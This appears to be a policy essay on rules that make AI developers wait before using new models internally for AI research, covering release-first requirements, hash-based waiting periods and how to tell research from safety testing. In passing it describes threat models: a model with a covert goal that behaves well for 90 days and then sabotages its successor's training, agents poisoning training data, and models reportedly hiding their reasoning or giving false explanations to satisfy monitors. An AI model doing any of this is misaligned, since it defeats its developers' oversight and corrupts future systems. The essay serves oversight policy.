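For Heron, which goes on sale on 9 June, research could start on 7 September, 189 days after staff first got the model, but the developer would have a strong reason to release it sooner. Patel fears that without this rule the best internal models will move further ahead of public ones, because preparing a release takes effort away from research and a leading company may expect to earn more by reaching superintelligence first. Under the rule, work on classifiers and secure hosting would also help the developer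 get to its next model.

A finding published at release would then arrive 90 days before the research it is supposed to govern. The system card wouldn't need to change at all. Outsiders would also have three months to check the developer's conclusions, and anyone could verify the release date. (Verifying that researchers hadn't used the model early would still require access to the company.)

The AI Futures Project argues in *Beware delaying public deployment* that holding back a release widens the gap between the developer and the public unless internal use slows down too. Patel's rule would also address this objection. Anthropic is holding back models until its misuse classifiers improve, and under the rule it could not use them to help build their successors in the meantime.

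### Is a model unsafe for the public unsafe for research?

Patel expects companies to reply that some models are too dangerous to release, and argues that using such models to build their successors is even more dangerous. On this view, the problems a company has to solve before releasing a model are a subset of those it has to solve before letting it do AI research. If monitors can't catch a model helping someone make a bioweapon, they can't be trusted to catch a group of agents poisoning the training data of future models. AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, restates this as the claim that a company should take the lower-stakes risk before the higher-stakes one.

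The subset claim is false if taken literally. A model that does exactly what any user asks would be dangerous to release, because some users would ask for help with a weapon. It would be much less dangerous in the hands of a few hundred vetted researchers, who have no such plans and whose requests the company can log. Patel's rule would hold this model back. But it would let through a model with a covert goal of influencing its successors. Such a model might behave well with customers for 90 days, since it gains nothing by misbehaving, and then sabotage the next training run.

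Public and internal use also rely on different safeguards. A company protects a public model with classifiers that block certain requests, and it can do little about what a customer does with an answer. Inside the company, it can control which files and networks an agent can reach, require human approval for important changes, and review everything the agent does. Good classifiers for biology questions are almost no evidence that those internal controls work. Three months of public use would mostly test protections other than the ones that matter for AI research.

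Patel's argument is much stronger when a company holds back a model because the company can't control it. Mills's anonymous sources say that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their best internal models can be safely released. They also describe models that are difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and some that hide their reasoning or give false explanations to satisfy human monitors. Limiting access to vetted users would not solve these problems. If the reports are accurate, they are a reason to keep these models out of AI research as well as off the market.

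Some employees think the problems are fixable, while others want companies to stop training new models entirely. Another suggestion is to keep the most capable models inside the companies and offer the public narrower products for fields such as science and mathematics. Patel's rule would forbid companies from using those internal models to build their successors. Anthropic's spokesperson partly agreed with Patel's premise, telling Mills that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models.

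Release also gives a better research tool to rivals, including companies abroad that the rule doesn't bind. Patel suggests that public models could refuse to do frontier machine learning research. Claude Fable 5's classifiers already do something similar. This approach wouldn't stop rivals from training on the model's other answers, and determined users might get around it, but it would probably reduce the problem.

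The 90 days would also be less informative about acceleration if the public version refused to do AI research, because customers couldn't discover how well the model does it. They could still find dishonesty, recklessness and ways around its safeguards, which would help a company assess alignment. Findings on research capability would have to come from evaluators with access to the unrestricted model, who don't need a public release to test it.

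Requiring companies to release a model before using it for research creates another risk. Every day a company spent on safeguards would also delay its next model, so a company in a close race might release before the safeguards were ready. A law could require the model to pass independent tests first, as Amodei's proposals on testing might. But if independent testers have to approve the model anyway, the remaining case for compulsory release depends largely on Patel's other aims, such as informing the public and preventing one company from concentrating power.

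### When is a model new?

All of these rules except regular assessment of the company depend on identifying a new model, which can be difficult because each snapshot may be only slightly better than the last.

Suppose a law covers any model that scores at least two points higher than its predecessor on Anthropic's capability index. At the recent pace of 29 points a year, weekly snapshots improve by about 0.6 points each. If the developer compares each snapshot with the one before, the law covers none of them, even though the model gains 29 points over the year.

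annawang's proposal avoids this by comparing each snapshot with the last model that completed its wait. In the example, the gap reaches two points after about 25 days. At that moment the whole model family comes under the rule, including early snapshots from pretraining. A separate minimum level of capability keeps the rule from covering large numbers of harmless models. If a developer claims that a model isn't covered and later finds that it is, it pays a penalty.

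Once the rule covers a family, each snapshot has its own waiting period. The developer sends an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, and for a set number of days after that may use the snapshot only for safety testing. annawang suggests starting at 10 days and possibly increasing to 90. Because any change to the weights produces a different hash, the developer can't file an early snapshot and later substitute a better one. Staff could still get a steady stream of upgrades, each a fixed number of days old. The AI Futures Project modelled a similar arrangement, applying the wait to every incremental improvement.

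The weak point is measuring which families qualify. Scores on such an index can be uncertain by several points, so nobody could reliably detect a two-point difference. A cautious regulator might skip the comparison and cover every snapshot above the minimum level. This would add paperwork and some pointless waits, but it seems better than setting a precise threshold that nobody can measure.

A hash also misses improvements that don't change the weights. A developer could give an approved model better tools, let it think for longer on each problem or run ten times as many copies. Any of these could speed up research without starting a new clock. Regular assessment of the company would catch such changes, and a limit on computing power might too. The AI Futures Project would rather cap the computing power that companies devote to AI research than block models at capability thresholds. Regulators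 enforcing a cap wouldn't need to determine which snapshot is new, but they would have to distinguish computing used for research from computing used to serve customers.

Patel's rule also depends on which versions count as the same model. It would let a company use Claude Mythos for AI research only if Claude Fable, the version with more safeguards, had also been available to the public. That treats the two as one model, which is reasonable because the safeguards are the main difference. It is less clear how the rule should apply if Anthropic kept training Mythos for two months after releasing Fable. If Fable's release date also counted for the improved Mythos, a company could release an early snapshot and do its research with a much better model. If every further round of training required another release and another 90 days, companies would have to update their public models constantly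 or leave their researchers with old ones.

A similar choice arises for assessments at internal use, though less is at stake. A developer could assess the first snapshot staff receive and write a short update for each later one. But the model could gradually change so much that short updates are no longer enough. Comparing every snapshot with the last fully assessed one would limit this risk, for the same reason as in annawang's rule.

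### Research, testing and safety work

A waiting period also has to separate forbidden research from permitted work. Anthropic's pledge separates them by purpose, covering research "aimed at" improving future capabilities, but the purpose is often unclear. An engineer might ask a new model to make code run faster on the company's chips, which lowers both the price of Claude for customers and the cost of the next training run. A safety team might ask it to build a test for dishonesty that another team later uses as a training task. Alignment research that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully also makes it a better research assistant.

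annawang's rule is stricter because it forbids every internal use except safety testing. This gives up some useful work, but it is much easier to check. An auditor can look at who has access to the model and which systems it can reach, without having to judge why somebody asked for a faster program. In an emergency, the auditor could authorise early use of one named snapshot for a specific incident, for example if a harmful model was already causing damage and the developer had just trained one that could counter it.

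Even with that rule, tests of research capability are awkward, because the best test is to have the model do AI research, which may produce results the company can use. Anthropic's external partners partly solved this for Mythos Preview by using an unpublished problem whose key insights they already knew. For open-ended problems, the company could keep the results from anyone who works on future models until the wait ended. An auditor could check that no code from the test entered the company's codebase, but not whether researchers used ideas they remembered from it.

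Training is the other difficult case. annawang would let a developer keep training a snapshot's own weights during its wait, because a ban would encourage developers to save fewer snapshots for testing. A ban would also let better methods accumulate, which could then cause a sudden jump in capability when training resumed. The exemption is practical, but it lets a model keep improving throughout its waiting period. If the model also writes the problems it trains on or grades its own answers, it is already helping to build a more capable version of itself, and a rule would have to specify whether that counts as training or research.
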